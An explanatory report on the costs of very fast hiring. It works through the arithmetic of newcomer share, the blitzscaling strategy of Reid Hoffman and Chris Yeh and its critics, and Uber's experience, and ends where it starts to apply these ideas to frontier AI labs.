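# The costs of very fast headcount growth: blitzscaling, the evidence on hiring speed, and frontier AI labs

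## What is the difference between growing large and growing fast?

An organisation's headcount is the number of people it employs, and its headcount growth rate is the percentage by which that number rises in a year. A company growing at 200% triples its staff. Most organisations grow slowly or not at all. Some young companies triple in a year, occasionally as a deliberate strategy that the investor Reid Hoffman and his co-author Chris Yeh call blitzscaling. Several frontier AI labs (the companies that train the most capable AI models) have grown more than tenfold since early 2023. Hiring at that pace probably has drawbacks beyond the added salaries, but their size is hard to establish, partly because people use "growth" to mean three different things.

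Size is the number of people an organisation has, speed is the rate at which that number grows, and timing is how early in its life the organisation starts to expand. A long-established bank with 50,000 employees is large and may be growing at 1% a year. A workshop that went from 7 people to 20 since last January is small but has grown by 186%. A start-up that takes on five salespeople before it knows whether anyone wants the product is scaling early, even if it then hires nobody for two years. Scaling early carries a separate risk, because the company commits people and money to an idea that may turn out to be wrong. That risk would remain even if the company chose every recruit well and trained them perfectly, so it has little to do with the growth rate.

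In 1959, the economist Edith Penrose distinguished a firm's size from the speed of its growth. Economists of her day mostly asked what size was best for a firm making a given product. Pitelis (2009), in *Edith Penrose's 'The Theory of the Growth of the Firm'*, explains that Penrose instead studied how firms grow, and concluded that a firm's rate of growth is limited but its eventual size is not. Managers who know the firm from the inside have to plan its expansion, and the firm cannot hire them from outside because they gain that knowledge only by working there, which takes time. Finishing one expansion frees managers for the next. Penrose also held that expanding has advantages of its own, "economies of growth", which are separate from any advantage in being big.

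### What a newcomer has to learn

Onboarding is the training, introductions and supervised work that turn a new hire into a productive colleague. In a new waiter's first week, for example, a restaurant manager might take her through the menu, the till and the allergen list, introduce her to the kitchen, and have her follow an experienced waiter for three shifts.

Over the next month she also learns things that her training didn't cover: anyone walking back to the kitchen carries dirty plates, all cash tips go in the jar, and nobody argues with the chef between seven and nine. Each of these is a norm, an expectation about behaviour that members of a group share and enforce on one another, whether or not it is written down. Socialisation is the process by which she learns norms, from colleagues as well as from formal training. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology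 of Normative Cognition* (2020), people who enter a community can pick up much of what they need without deliberate teaching, and members enforce norms in ways that range from a correction or a disapproving look to gossip and ostracism.

Researchers often use "onboarding" and "socialisation" almost interchangeably, but the difference matters here because a company can schedule more onboarding whenever it likes, while socialisation depends heavily on who else is at work. *New Horizons for Newcomer Organizational Socialization* (Bauer, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 256 studies of how people settle into jobs and treats experienced insiders as a main source of information, feedback and support. Some organisations pair each recruit with an experienced member who acts as a role model, while others largely leave recruits to work things out alone. Earlier meta-analyses found that newcomers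 adjusted better under the more structured approach, but these findings are mostly correlations, and organisations that structure their onboarding may be better run in other ways.

How long someone stays new depends on the job. In *How long are newcomers new in different occupations?*, Capitano, Mishra and colleagues (2021) asked 161 board members of professional associations about 35 occupations. Their estimates of the time needed to master the work averaged about 4 months for waiting staff, 21 for cooks and 30 for computer analysts. These individual figures are imprecise because only three to ten people rated each occupation, and those rating cooks disagreed widely. The pattern across occupations is more reliable, with mastering the tasks taking over 14 months longer than understanding one's role or feeling accepted by colleagues. The arithmetic below counts everyone as a newcomer for one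 year, a convention that is too long for waiting staff and too short for computer analysts.

### The newcomer share

The newcomer share is the fraction of current employees who joined within the past year. It can be calculated from the growth rate g and the attrition a, the share of existing employees who leave in a year.

Take a firm that starts the year with N people. During the year aN of them leave, so (1 − a)N remain; call these the veterans. By the end of the year the firm employs (1 + g)N people. Veterans therefore make up (1 − a)/(1 + g) of the staff, and everybody else is a newcomer:

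s = 1 − (1 − a)/(1 + g)

The firm has to replace its leavers as well as grow, so it needs (g + a)N newcomers. Dividing veterans by newcomers gives (1 − a)/(g + a) veterans for each newcomer.

Two hypothetical firms each grow from 1,000 people to 3,000 with 10% attrition, but one does it in a single year while the other grows 30% a year.

| | Growing 200% in one year | Growing 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
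| Time to reach 3,000 people | 1 year | about 4.2 years |
| Newcomer share at the end of a year | 70% | 31% |
| Veterans per newcomer | 0.43 | 2.25 |
| People hired along the way | 2,100 | about 2,700 |

The fast firm ends its year with 900 veterans and 2,100 newcomers. The slow firm ends its first year with 900 veterans and 400 newcomers, and keeps the same proportions each year after that. Both finish at the same size, but the slow firm has about two veterans to help each recruit, while the fast firm has only one for every two or more recruits. The slow firm hires more people in total (bottom row) because it has four years in which to lose staff and replace them. It therefore does more onboarding altogether, but veterans outnumber newcomers every year. At 10% attrition, newcomers start to outnumber veterans once growth passes 80% a year.

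Even the slow firm is fairly fast by ordinary standards. In January 2026, 20.6% of American wage and salary workers had been with their employer for a year or less, down from 22.2% two years earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employee Tenure in 2026* (2026). The slow firm's share of newcomers is about one and a half times the 2026 figure, and the fast firm's is more than three times that figure.

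The calculation assumes that nobody hired during the year leaves within it, which is false. Bauer and colleagues cite an estimate that over a third of new hires leave in their first year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) reports that separations (people quitting, losing their jobs or retiring) averaged 3.3% of American jobs a month in 2025, or about 40% over the year. If everyone who left had been a long-standing employee and had been replaced, about 40% of workers would have been newcomers the following January. The actual figure was half that, so roughly half of all separations involved people hired within the year, though the two surveys count slightly different things.

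The false assumption doesn't affect the year-end newcomer share, which stays at 70% however many recruits come and go, provided that a counts only people who were there at the start. (A company-wide turnover rate would be too high, because it includes recruits who left.) But the assumption does understate the workload. If a third of the fast firm's recruits left within the year, it would have to hire 3,150 people to keep 2,100, and its 900 veterans would have spent time on 1,050 people who were no longer there.

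The share is also only an average. A firm that puts all its recruits into a new office may have almost no veterans there and plenty everywhere else. The formula also doesn't describe what newcomers absorb. In *Culture and Demography in Organizations*, Harrison and Carroll combined hiring, socialisation and turnover in one formal model and explored it by computer simulation.

### Costs of speed and costs of size

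Growing fast could plausibly cause four kinds of harm. Selection may get worse, because the same interviewers have to judge more candidates each week. Training may get thin. Managers may have more new people than they can direct. Norms may also weaken, though that depends on whom recruits copy as well as on the share of newcomers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two tendencies that researchers attribute to human learners, copying the majority and copying people of high standing. A 70% newcomer share is alarming if recruits mostly follow the majority, but 900 veterans may be enough to maintain the norms if recruits mostly follow respected seniors.

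Some problems come from size itself. A bigger organisation needs more layers of management, and each person knows a smaller share of their colleagues. When a firm grows from 1,000 people to 3,000, the number of possible pairs of people rises ninefold, from 499,500 to about 4.5 million. That number is the same whether the firm grew slowly or quickly.

A rough way to separate the costs of speed from the costs of size is to ask what would happen if the firm hired only to replace leavers. After twelve months, the share of newcomers at the fast firm would have fallen from 70% to 10%, and most of the training burden would have gone too, but the extra layers of management would remain. The test is imperfect because some costs of speed also last. Badly chosen recruits may stay for years, and a norm that lapsed during the rush may never return.

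Practitioners seldom distinguish growing large from growing fast. The engineering manager Will Larson joined Uber, the ride-hailing company, when it had almost 1,000 employees and was doubling every six months, or growing 300% a year. In *Productivity in the age of hypergrowth*, he describes a case he admits is close to the worst, a team with two untrained engineers for each trained one. Each untrained engineer does a third of a normal workload, and teaching them takes half of the trained engineer's week, so the three together produce the work of 1.16 trained engineers. Interviewing candidates reduces that to 1.06, and on-call duty, the hours that trained engineers spend fixing faults, reduces it to less than one. Larson also lists other costs, including new management layers, extra teams to coordinate and more outages from more frequent software changes.

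Training and interviewing come from growing fast, while management layers, coordination and most on-call duty come from being large. Larson concedes that the comparison is unfair about on-call duty, because smaller teams have faults to fix too. Once the two recruits know the job and the interviewing stops, the same three engineers, each still losing five hours of a 40-hour week to on-call duty, would do the work of about 2.6 engineers. On Larson's numbers, nearly all of the loss is therefore temporary. But Larson, a manager, chose these numbers as an illustration and measured none of them.

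### Why the two are hard to tell apart in data

Size and speed are hard to separate, partly because most companies start with a handful of people. Among companies of the same age, the big ones are therefore, almost by definition, the ones that grew fastest. A researcher who finds more misconduct at five-year-old companies with 5,000 employees than at five-year-old companies with 50 can't tell whether size or speed is responsible. Comparing the big ones with older companies of the same size controls for size but makes age a possible explanation, because the older companies have had longer to write their procedures and lose their worst managers.

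Measuring growth in percentages also distorts comparisons between small and large companies. A company that grows from 10 people to 30 has the same growth rate as one that grows from 1,000 to 3,000, but it adds 20 people instead of 2,000. Any ranking by growth rate will therefore consist mostly of very small companies, which differ from large ones in many ways unrelated to hiring.

A firm can also have a high newcomer share without growing. When g is zero, s equals a, so a firm that stays the same size and loses 31% of its starting staff each year has the same newcomer share as the slow firm in the example. Restaurants come closer to this than most employers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put monthly separations in January 2026 at 6.1% of jobs in accommodation and food services, against 3.2% in the information industry. Restaurants cope with this turnover, which is evidence that an organisation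 can function with a constant stream of newcomers, though the evidence is stronger for jobs that take four months to learn than for jobs that take thirty months.

A company's success can also determine how fast it hires. Companies often hire quickly because customers want what they sell, and the revenue hides any harm the hiring does, while companies in trouble stop hiring. For that reason alone, a simple comparison of fast-growing and slow-growing companies will tend to make speed look harmless or even beneficial.

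Finally, the effects of fast hiring appear late. One of Larson's colleagues at Uber remarked that "our process is always six months behind our headcount". By the time the effects show, the company is already big, so its size is the obvious thing to blame. The best test would compare real pairs of firms like the two above, which have the same final size and attrition and differ only in how fast they grew. Such pairs are rare, and even in the invented pair the slow firm reaches 3,000 people three years after the fast one, when it may be selling into a different market.

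## What does blitzscaling recommend, and are its critics right?

A firm that takes four years to grow from 1,000 people to 3,000 may train every recruit well and still lose, because a faster rival has already signed up the customers. Reid Hoffman built the idea of blitzscaling around that danger. He had been a senior manager at PayPal, co-founded LinkedIn, and became a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock. In autumn 2015 he began teaching a Stanford class called Technology-Enabled Blitzscaling with John Lilly, Allen Blue and Chris Yeh. He explained the idea in a 2016 interview with the *Harvard Business Review*, which 36Kr's *创业公司* (2017) reprints in full. Hoffman and Yeh then expanded it into a book, *Blitzscaling* (2018).

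Hoffman took the name, with some misgivings, from the German blitzkrieg of the Second World War. As he describes it, troops carried only what they needed and outran their supply lines. Halfway to the target, they had to either turn back or abandon those lines and go on, which meant they would win big or lose big.

### A definition built on uncertainty

*The Blitzscaling Basics* (Hoffman and Yeh, 2019) defines blitzscaling as "prioritizing speed over efficiency in the face of uncertainty" and compares it with three other ways of growing. The four differ in what the company puts first and how sure it is that the growth will be worthwhile.

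| | Outcome uncertain | Outcome fairly certain |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency first | Classic start-up growth | Classic scale-up growth |
| Speed first | Blitzscaling | Fastscaling |

On this definition, no particular growth rate counts as blitzscaling. A factory that triples its staff in a year to fill signed orders is fastscaling. With 10% attrition, 70% of its staff are new at the end of the year, the same share as at a start-up that triples its staff without knowing whether its product will sell. Both face the problems of hiring quickly, but the start-up also risks finding that nobody wants the product.

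Some of the companies that Hoffman and Yeh hold up as examples hired extremely fast. Amazon grew from 151 employees in 1996 to 7,600 in 1999, or about 270% a year. If it grew steadily and a tenth of its staff left each year, roughly three-quarters of its employees at the end of each year had been there for less than twelve months.

Because uncertainty is part of the definition, blitzscaling overlaps with early scaling, though Hoffman is not entirely consistent about how much. In the 2016 interview, he says it usually starts after a company has shown that people want its product. On Greylock's podcast *Blitzscaling From Startup to Scaleup*, he asks founders whether pouring in jet fuel will make them take off or hit the mountain. But he allows exceptions for runaway hits such as PayPal, and Hackford (2019), in *Blitzscaling*, reports him saying that founders hire staff when they may not yet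 fully understand the business model or the market. Findings about early scaling, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce presents as findings about blitzscaling, therefore apply to only some blitzscalers.

Hoffman divides a company's life into stages by headcount. He calls the numbers estimates, and says that nothing changes abruptly at exactly 150 people.

| Stage | Employees | What is typical |
|---|---|---|
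| Family | Single digits, up to about 15 | Founders raise money and work out what the product is |
| Tribe | Tens, up to about 150 | A first version is on sale and everybody works on one priority |
| Village | Hundreds | Blitzscaling has usually begun, and new functions and side projects appear |
| City | Thousands | Several products, specialised departments, far less tolerance for breakdowns |
| Nation | More than 10,000 | The public expects the company to behave like an established institution |

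These differences come with size, so a company meets them however slowly it grows, but faster growth leaves it less time between them. At 300% a year, a company goes from 150 people to 1,500 in about 20 months. At 30% a year, the same growth takes almost nine years. The slower company therefore has much longer to benefit from the work of building a reporting structure or a set of engineering tools that suits a few hundred people. Much of Hoffman's advice about staff follows from this difference in time.

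### When Hoffman and Yeh recommend it

According to SupplyChainBrain, Yeh lists four conditions: a huge market, a powerful means of distribution, good gross margins and strong network effects. Gross margin is the share of the price left after the direct cost of supplying the product. A product has network effects when each additional user makes it more valuable to the others. Hoffman says LinkedIn was worth little until millions of people had joined.

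Each condition supports a different step in the argument. A huge market makes the gamble worth taking, and distribution lets the company reach customers quickly enough to win that market. High margins let later sales repay the money spent on growing. Network effects discourage users from leaving for later competitors. Hoffman and Yeh also describe a first-scaler advantage, in which the company that gets big first attracts the best recruits and the most investment, and so grows faster still. Competition matters because a company with no rival in sight has little reason to spend extra to grow quickly.

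Their opening example is Airbnb, which in early 2011 had 40 employees, one office and $7 million in funding. A German imitator, Wimdu, launched that March with $90 million and within weeks had hired 400 people and opened 20 offices across Europe. Wimdu's backers offered to sell it to Airbnb for a 25% stake in Airbnb. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, refused. He raised $112 million, bought a smaller German competitor and had nine international offices by the following spring. Airbnb's bookings grew tenfold in a little over a year, and it eventually beat Wimdu.

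Hoffman and Yeh present this as a victory for blitzscaling, and Chesky himself said that the rivalry had forced Airbnb to grow faster than it otherwise would have. But Wimdu, the company that lost, had hired faster. Within weeks of its founding it took on ten times as many people as Airbnb employed, and it had far more money. Hoffman told Chesky at the time that Airbnb could win because it already benefited from network effects, and that merging the two companies' cultures and managements might be fatal. The story supports rapid expansion by a company that already has a product people use, but it doesn't support the idea that the company that hires more people wins.

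### The rules about staff

In the interview that 36Kr reprints, Hoffman concedes that blitzscaling is "always managerially inefficient". He says that a company may need to hire as many "warm bodies" as it can while somehow keeping up the quality of its hires and its culture, and he gives three examples of how companies did this.

Uber managers asked each newly hired engineer to name the three best engineers from their last job, then sent the engineers they named offers without an interview or a reference check. In 2000, when PayPal was overwhelmed by angry customers, it flew about a fifth of its staff to Omaha on four consecutive weekends to interview applicants in groups. Within six weeks it had 100 people answering customers' emails. Google hired only people with very high grades from elite universities. This rule shut out capable candidates, and employees resented being unable to bring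 in friends they knew to be good. But it was quick to apply, and Hoffman thinks it helped keep the culture coherent.

Uber and Google were saving the time of people who already knew the company, which Edith Penrose thought limited a firm's growth. PayPal used a great deal of that time at once. A former colleague may know more about an engineer's work than an interviewer can learn in an hour, so Uber's method is less careless than it sounds. But a recruit who has been at Uber for a week can't judge whether an old colleague would suit the company, and has an obvious motive to name friends. Hoffman gives no figures on how the uninterviewed engineers performed or how many stayed.

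He goes further in an article reprinted in China Daily's *7 Counterintuitive Rules for Growing Your Business Super-Fast* (2019), where he advises founders to "Hire Ms. Right Now, Not Ms. Right". He is talking mainly about executives, and about fit more than quality. Somebody who has managed 1,000 people may be a poor choice to run a company of ten, because the skills differ. The rule also means that a person who suits the present stage may not suit the next one, and that the company should then let her go. At 300% growth, the next stage may be less than two years away.

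Another rule is to tolerate "bad" management. A company growing at 300% may have to reorganise three times in a year, promote people before they are ready, and replace those who fail. Hoffman's example is PayPal, where managers held no career conversations with employees and did nothing to build teams beyond choosing their members. He argues that because nobody's role was settled, people accepted being moved to deal with fraud losses or a new threat from eBay. That may be true, but PayPal could also have succeeded in spite of its management, and Hoffman doesn't compare it with a similar company that was managed well.

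The rule with the best argument behind it is to let some fires burn, which means leaving some problems unsolved. Suppose the engineers are frustrated because they lack good development tools. Normally a manager would assign people to build some. But if the engineering team is about to triple, the tools will soon be obsolete, so the manager leaves the engineers frustrated and works on whatever might put the company out of business this month. Hoffman applies the same reasoning to teams that work badly together.

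The reasoning works for tools because growth removes the old problem along with the old solution. But if people on a team hide mistakes from one another, the recruits who triple its size may learn to do the same, which would spread the problem.

Hoffman says that almost every blitzscaling organisation he has seen up close had "a lot of internal unhappiness", mostly about vague roles and general disorder. He thinks excitement at being part of something that is succeeding holds such companies together. Hoffman and Yeh add that employees of a fast-growing company earn market salaries and hold shares that may make them rich. These rewards depend on continued growth. If it stalls, employees still face the disorder but lose their reasons for putting up with it.

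He also says that a fast-growing company has to rely on colleagues to hold one another accountable, because the hierarchy can't do it alone. The company then depends heavily on its norms when most of the people who would have to enforce them are new.

### Which problems can wait

A manager who lets fires burn needs a way to tell which ones are safe to leave. In the book's chapter *Responsible Blitzscaling*, Hoffman and Yeh classify each risk as known or unknown and as systemic or nonsystemic. A systemic risk can damage or destroy a whole system, while a nonsystemic one stays in one part of it. The company then chooses among four responses.

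A company can respond to a risk in four ways. It can act at once, as Airbnb did in 2011 after a guest wrecked a host's home. Other hosts might have stopped trusting the service, so Chesky apologised publicly and guaranteed hosts against up to $50,000 of damage. A company can also apply a temporary fix, as PayPal did by absorbing its users' fraud losses while it built better detection. It can note the problem and commit to dealing with it later, as PayPal did with the possibility of criminals using its service while volumes were small. Or it can ignore the problem, which Hoffman and Yeh reserve for nonsystemic risks that are not worth the effort of analysing.

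Hoffman and Yeh recognise that a local risk can become a systemic one as a company grows. Lax handling of personal data is a local problem at a social network for a few universities, but at Facebook's present size it affects a whole society. They therefore assign duties by headcount stage. A family or tribe should define its mission and consider how its success would affect everybody else. It should also build a varied network of contacts, because rushed companies recruit through friends and can end up with a homogeneous staff. A village should ask which problems will be impossible, not just difficult, to fix at scale. By the time the company is a city or a nation, it has to deal with everything it postponed.

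This is more careful than the slogans, but it is hard to apply. A company that hasn't analysed a risk can hardly know that the risk is local. The word "system" can also mean either the company or the world. Hosts losing faith in Airbnb is a systemic risk to Airbnb, while the chapter's examples of systemic risk to society include nuclear war and an engineered pandemic. A founder worried about survival will notice threats to the company much sooner than threats to strangers. At a Stanford conference on AI ethics and policy, Hoffman gave a broader test that partly answers this objection. VentureBeat reports him saying that start-ups should deal proactively with anything that could be catastrophic for individuals or that puts a large number of users at risk, as well as with systemic risks to the company.

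It is also unclear whether founders can leave weakening norms for later. At the museum event that Hackford describes, Hoffman insisted that companies get their culture right from the beginning. Software Engineering Daily's *Blitzscaling with Chris Yeh* (2019) likewise warns that aggressive growth can harm a culture in ways that are very hard to repair. Yet Hoffman also advises ignoring dysfunctional teams for a while. A founder following both pieces of advice has to know when a bad habit in one team has become part of the company's culture, and neither Hoffman nor Yeh offers a way to tell.

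### The bet in numbers

Hoffman and Yeh accept that blitzscaling wastes money and raises the chance of failure. They argue that when a market is up for grabs, the winner can afford the waste, and being frugal doesn't help a company that loses. If the prize is big enough and the competition intense enough, they write, blitzscaling becomes "a rational, even optimal strategy". This is a claim about expected value, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

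Here is a version with invented numbers. The company that comes first in a market will be worth $1,000 million, the runner-up $100 million and everyone else nothing. Growing at a measured pace costs a start-up $50 million and gives it a 10% chance of coming first, a 50% chance of coming second and a 40% chance of failing. Growing fast costs $150 million and changes those chances to 30%, 10% and 60%. In millions of dollars:

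Measured: 0.10 × 1,000 + 0.50 × 100 − 50 = 100

Fast: 0.30 × 1,000 + 0.10 × 100 − 150 = 160

Fast growth is the better bet, even though it costs three times as much and fails 1.5 times as often. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change | Measured | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 160 |
| First place is worth 400 and second place 300 | 140 | 0 |
| Speed raises the chance of winning only to 20%, and failure to 70% | 100 | 60 |
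| Hasty hiring makes a winning company worth a fifth less | 100 | 100 |
| The rivals grow fast too | −40 | −20 |

The result reverses most sharply when the prize is shared more evenly. In a market without strong network effects, where the runner-up does almost as well as the leader, spending heavily for a better chance of first place makes no sense. Speed must also improve the odds substantially. With the other figures unchanged, fast growth beats the measured pace only if it gives at least a 24% chance of winning.

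The fourth row introduces the subject of this report. Hoffman and Yeh mostly treat disorder as something the company bears while it is growing, like the extra $100 million it spends here. If some of the disorder is permanent, it also reduces the value of winning. In this example, losing only a fifth of that value wipes out the advantage of growing fast, so it matters a great deal whether poor hiring and lapsed norms correct themselves once the rush is over.

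For the last row, assume that fast rivals cut a fast company's chance of first place to 10% and leave it a 30% chance of second. A measured company facing the same rivals has a 10% chance of second place and no chance of first. Every company now loses money on average, but each would lose more by holding back than by matching the others' speed. A founder who says that slowing down would hurt her company is right, but she would have been better off if nobody had sped up, or if she had never entered the market.

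Expected value is a better guide for investors than for employees. An investor with money in thirty such companies can cover the losses from many failures with one success, while an employee works at only one of them. The expected-value calculation also leaves out harm to anyone outside the company.

### The economic objections

In 2019 the publisher Tim O'Reilly, who built O'Reilly Media over forty years without venture capital, attacked the evidence for blitzscaling. His essay *The fundamental problem with Silicon Valley's favorite growth strategy* describes blitzscaling as "survivorship bias masquerading as a strategy", survivorship bias being the error of judging a strategy only by the cases that succeeded. O'Reilly says that for every PayPal, hundreds or thousands of dotcom companies grew without knowing how they would make money and never worked it out.

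Suppose that 30 of the world's 50 most successful young companies had blitzscaled. If 100 companies had tried it, the strategy worked 30% of the time, and if 10,000 had tried it, 0.3% of the time. The list of winners would be the same in both cases. So even if Hoffman and Yeh are right that blitzscaling is "the main pattern" by which major new companies establish themselves, a founder can't work out her own chances from that.

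O'Reilly also denies that the famous winners blitzscaled. Google raised only $36 million before it went public, about as much as the ride-hailing company Sidecar had raised when it shut down. Amazon raised $108 million in venture capital. Facebook raised $2.3 billion, but according to insiders it ran close to break-even from fairly early on. He argues that these companies grew because customers wanted what they offered, and that their hypergrowth was a result of their success, not its cause.

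Hoffman and Yeh (2019) responded that March in *The pioneers of Silicon Valley's fast culture on how to grow quickly*. They called O'Reilly's argument impassioned, took him to be accusing their book of encouraging irresponsible and even dangerous behaviour, and said their subject was how to grow quickly without growing recklessly. They answer the point about Google and Facebook more clearly in *The Blitzscaling Basics*, where they say that both companies began with efficient start-up growth, blitzscaled once they had a product people wanted, and later slowed down. They also admit that luck plays a larger role than founders and investors like to think.

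O'Reilly is right that the case for blitzscaling suffers from survivorship bias, and a sequence of stages fitted to famous companies after they succeeded doesn't answer his objection. But his counterexamples have the same weakness. He praises companies that grew from their own revenue, including the email company Mailchimp, the software firm Atlassian and the snack maker RxBar, but doesn't mention how many self-funded companies stayed tiny or closed. In the 1990s his own company, O'Reilly Media, had an early lead with a web portal and with a web server, and lost both markets to companies with far more capital. He is content with that outcome because he wanted to keep control of his company, but a founder who wanted to win those markets would have agreed with Hoffman.

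The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. O'Reilly thinks Hoffman and Yeh explain well when the strategy makes sense, calls it a good strategy for Airbnb, and says his wife's non-profit, Code for America, has its own opportunity to blitzscale. He objects that the book oversells an approach that suits few companies.

The critics are also talking mostly about money. When O'Reilly says that Google and Amazon "scaled sustainably", he means that they didn't depend on investors to cover the cost of winning customers. A company can do that while hiring very rapidly. Amazon multiplied its staff fifty-fold in the three years to 1999, so it can be both O'Reilly's example of financial restraint and Hoffman's example of blitzscaling. Knowing whether a company made a profit therefore isn't enough to determine the costs of fast hiring.

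*Blitzscaling* (Kuratko, Holt and Neubert, 2020) sorts cases into successes, failures and companies that compromised their ethics, and draws lessons meant to help new ventures use the strategy well. Including failed companies avoids the crudest form of survivorship bias and can reveal how things go wrong, but not how often, because a researcher who picks cases to illustrate each outcome also sets the proportion of failures.

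Two law professors, Wansley and Weinstein (2023), argue in *Venture Predation* that some venture-backed start-ups practise predatory pricing, which means selling below cost to drive out competitors and then charging more once they have gone. Since a 1993 Supreme Court decision, plaintiffs in American courts have had to show that the company had a reasonable prospect of recovering its losses, and almost none have managed it. Wansley and Weinstein respond that the people behind the strategy can profit even if the company never recovers those losses. Investors supply the cash, the start-up underprices its rivals and takes the market, and the early investors and founders then sell their shares to someone who believes that monopoly profits are coming.

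Defenders of blitzscaling can reply that a subsidy is often just cheap advertising. Hoffman says that PayPal paid $10 to each new customer and $10 to whoever referred them, when winning a customer through advertising cost about $40. If a product becomes more useful as more people join, paying early users may also leave everyone better off. The reply is strongest for companies whose costs fall, or whose product improves, as they grow. Wansley and Weinstein contend that Uber never developed a superior product or a cost advantage, and Weinstein told Fortune (2023) that it "prevailed through burning cash, not through being better".

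Pricing is separate from hiring, since a company could sell below cost with a small, stable staff. But the point about selling shares early also bears on headcount. If the effects of hasty hiring take a year or more to appear, investors who plan to sell before then have little reason to object. Wansley and Weinstein don't make this argument, and it would apply only where the buyers of the shares don't notice the damage.

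### People, management and the case of Uber

The economic critics say little about employees. O'Reilly's main point about people is that blitzscaling favours hard-charging and often ruthless founders. Taneja (2022), a venture capitalist, argues in *The Era of Blitzscaling Is Over* that hypergrowth damages companies and people. Blitzscaling's advocates make some of the most specific admissions about its problems. Hoffman describes unhappiness and managers promoted too soon, and Hoffman and Yeh warn that companies can become important to society before they have matured, resulting in problematic cultures and questionable decisions. They also say that the software company Oracle nearly went bankrupt because it pursued sales so single-mindedly around 1990 that its technology and finance departments fell behind.

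Uber is the case that both sides know best. At the pace Will Larson described, it would have grown from 1,000 employees to 4,000 in a year. With 10% attrition, about 78% of employees at the end of that year would have been newcomers. Hoffman says Uber also sent engineers job offers without meeting them.

The results included rapid growth, large losses and serious misconduct. In New York, ride-hailing apps, of which Uber was the biggest, increased their share of combined taxi and ride-hailing trips from 12% in January 2015 to 76% five years later. Uber raised about $24 billion from private investors and lost $3 billion or more in each of the three years before it went public in 2019. O'Reilly recounts that it also deceived regulators, spied on passengers and tolerated a culture of sexual harassment, until the board asked its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, to resign.

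Fast hiring probably contributed very little to Uber's deception of regulators. O'Reilly reports that Kalanick had called a service using ordinary drivers in their own cars illegal, but that Uber announced one the day before its rival Lyft launched, when all it had was a press release. Uber's leaders made that decision, and a slower-growing company with excellent training might have carried it out just as willingly and perhaps more competently.

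The spying on passengers is less clear-cut. Employees can look up passengers' journeys improperly only if they have access to the data and nobody checks how they use it. Such gaps are common in companies that postpone their internal controls, and Hoffman explicitly says that a blitzscaling company might invest less in security to move faster. But the company's leaders could have closed the gap if they had wanted to, and employees learn what is acceptable from what leaders tolerate.

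The case that fast hiring was a contributing cause is strongest for sexual harassment. Stopping harassment depends on managers who know how to handle a complaint, a personnel department with time to investigate, and colleagues who object. All three are likely to be scarce where most people are new and many managers were promoted early. But O'Reilly describes the harassment as "tolerated", which implies that people with the power to act knew and did nothing. Inexperience can explain why a complaint is mishandled, but it doesn't explain well why senior people would repeatedly ignore harassment.

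Comparisons with other companies help only a little. Lyft competed in the same market, also spent heavily to grow, and gained customers and drivers who had come to see Uber as amoral. That points to leadership rather than speed as the cause of Uber's problems, but Lyft raised $4.9 billion to Uber's $24.3 billion and grew less aggressively, so the two companies differed in speed as well. Amazon in the late 1990s is a slightly better comparison. Its headcount grew by about 270% a year, nearly Uber's pace, and O'Reilly, a critic of reckless growth, counts it among the companies that scaled sustainably. But he was judging Amazon's finances, not its workplace, and warehouse workers in 1999 did very different jobs from software engineers at Uber.

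The most defensible reading is that Uber's leaders chose the misconduct that made it notorious, while its fast hiring plausibly weakened the people and procedures that might have contained some of it. The leaders also chose to hire that fast, so the two causes are not fully separate. Under Hoffman's rules, a founder who triples the staff and decides that bad management can wait is making a single decision that contributes to both the misconduct and the weaker safeguards.

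Hoffman can reply that he tells founders to be embarrassed by their first product, "not ashamed or indicted", and Uber's treatment of regulators plainly fails that test. But if every blitzscaler that behaves badly is said to have blitzscaled irresponsibly, no scandal can count against the strategy. A fairer test is whether companies that follow the staff rules get into this kind of trouble more often than similar companies that don't, but neither side has collected the data for it.

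### The extension to AI companies

O'Reilly (2024) returned to the subject five years later in *AI Has an Uber Problem*, which argues that a few wealthy investors were choosing the winners in AI before customers had a chance to, much as they had in ride-hailing. He concedes that Uber and Lyft spent their billions on subsidising fares, whereas large AI models really are expensive to train, and he approves of using capital to build something new, as the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX did. But he worries that investors who put in billions expect a hundredfold return, which AI companies may be able to deliver only by crushing the competition. He cites as early signs the reports that OpenAI had trained its models on pirated material, OpenAI's moves into the most profitable uses of AI, and the partnerships that tie AI start-ups to Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

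Hoffman, blitzscaling's author, has been closer to AI companies than its critic has. He predicted in the 2016 interview that machine learning would make growth faster still. In April 2017 he hosted an event on growing companies with Sam Altman, who was then known mainly for backing start-ups and is now OpenAI's chief executive. In the transcript, Y Combinator's *From Startup to Scaleup*, Hoffman says that Altman's Stanford class on start-ups inspired the blitzscaling class. Hoffman later sat on OpenAI's board and co-founded another AI company, Inflection. *Reid Hoffman, the cofounder of LinkedIn, says not to 'fumble the future'* (Sternlicht, 2023) reports that he warned against overthinking AI's risks. None of this shows that any AI lab followed his rules when hiring.

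O'Reilly's 2024 argument is about capital and competition, and he doesn't discuss hiring. The difference between raising money quickly and hiring quickly matters more for AI labs than it did for Uber, because a lab can spend billions on computing with only a few hundred employees. A huge investment round is therefore weak evidence that a lab is hiring people faster than it can absorb them.

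## Why might each new hire cost more when many arrive at once?

Hiring many people at once is harder than buying many computers, because existing employees have to find, interview and teach the recruits. The company may run out of candidates who are easy to recruit, employees may not have enough time to teach everyone, and some lessons may take a year however many teachers there are. The evidence that fast hiring makes recruitment more expensive per hire is fairly good, but the evidence that it makes teaching more expensive is much weaker.

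### Why experienced managers limit growth

Edith Penrose argued that the time managers need to learn a firm from the inside limits how fast it can grow. *The Dynamics of Japanese Firm Growth in U.S. Industries* (Tan and Mahoney, 2007) explains that new managers can't get this knowledge from a handbook, because the way the firm makes decisions is too complex to write down. They learn by working with existing managers, which takes up both groups' time. The firm later gets that time back, as problems that once needed a meeting become routine and last year's recruits can teach this year's.

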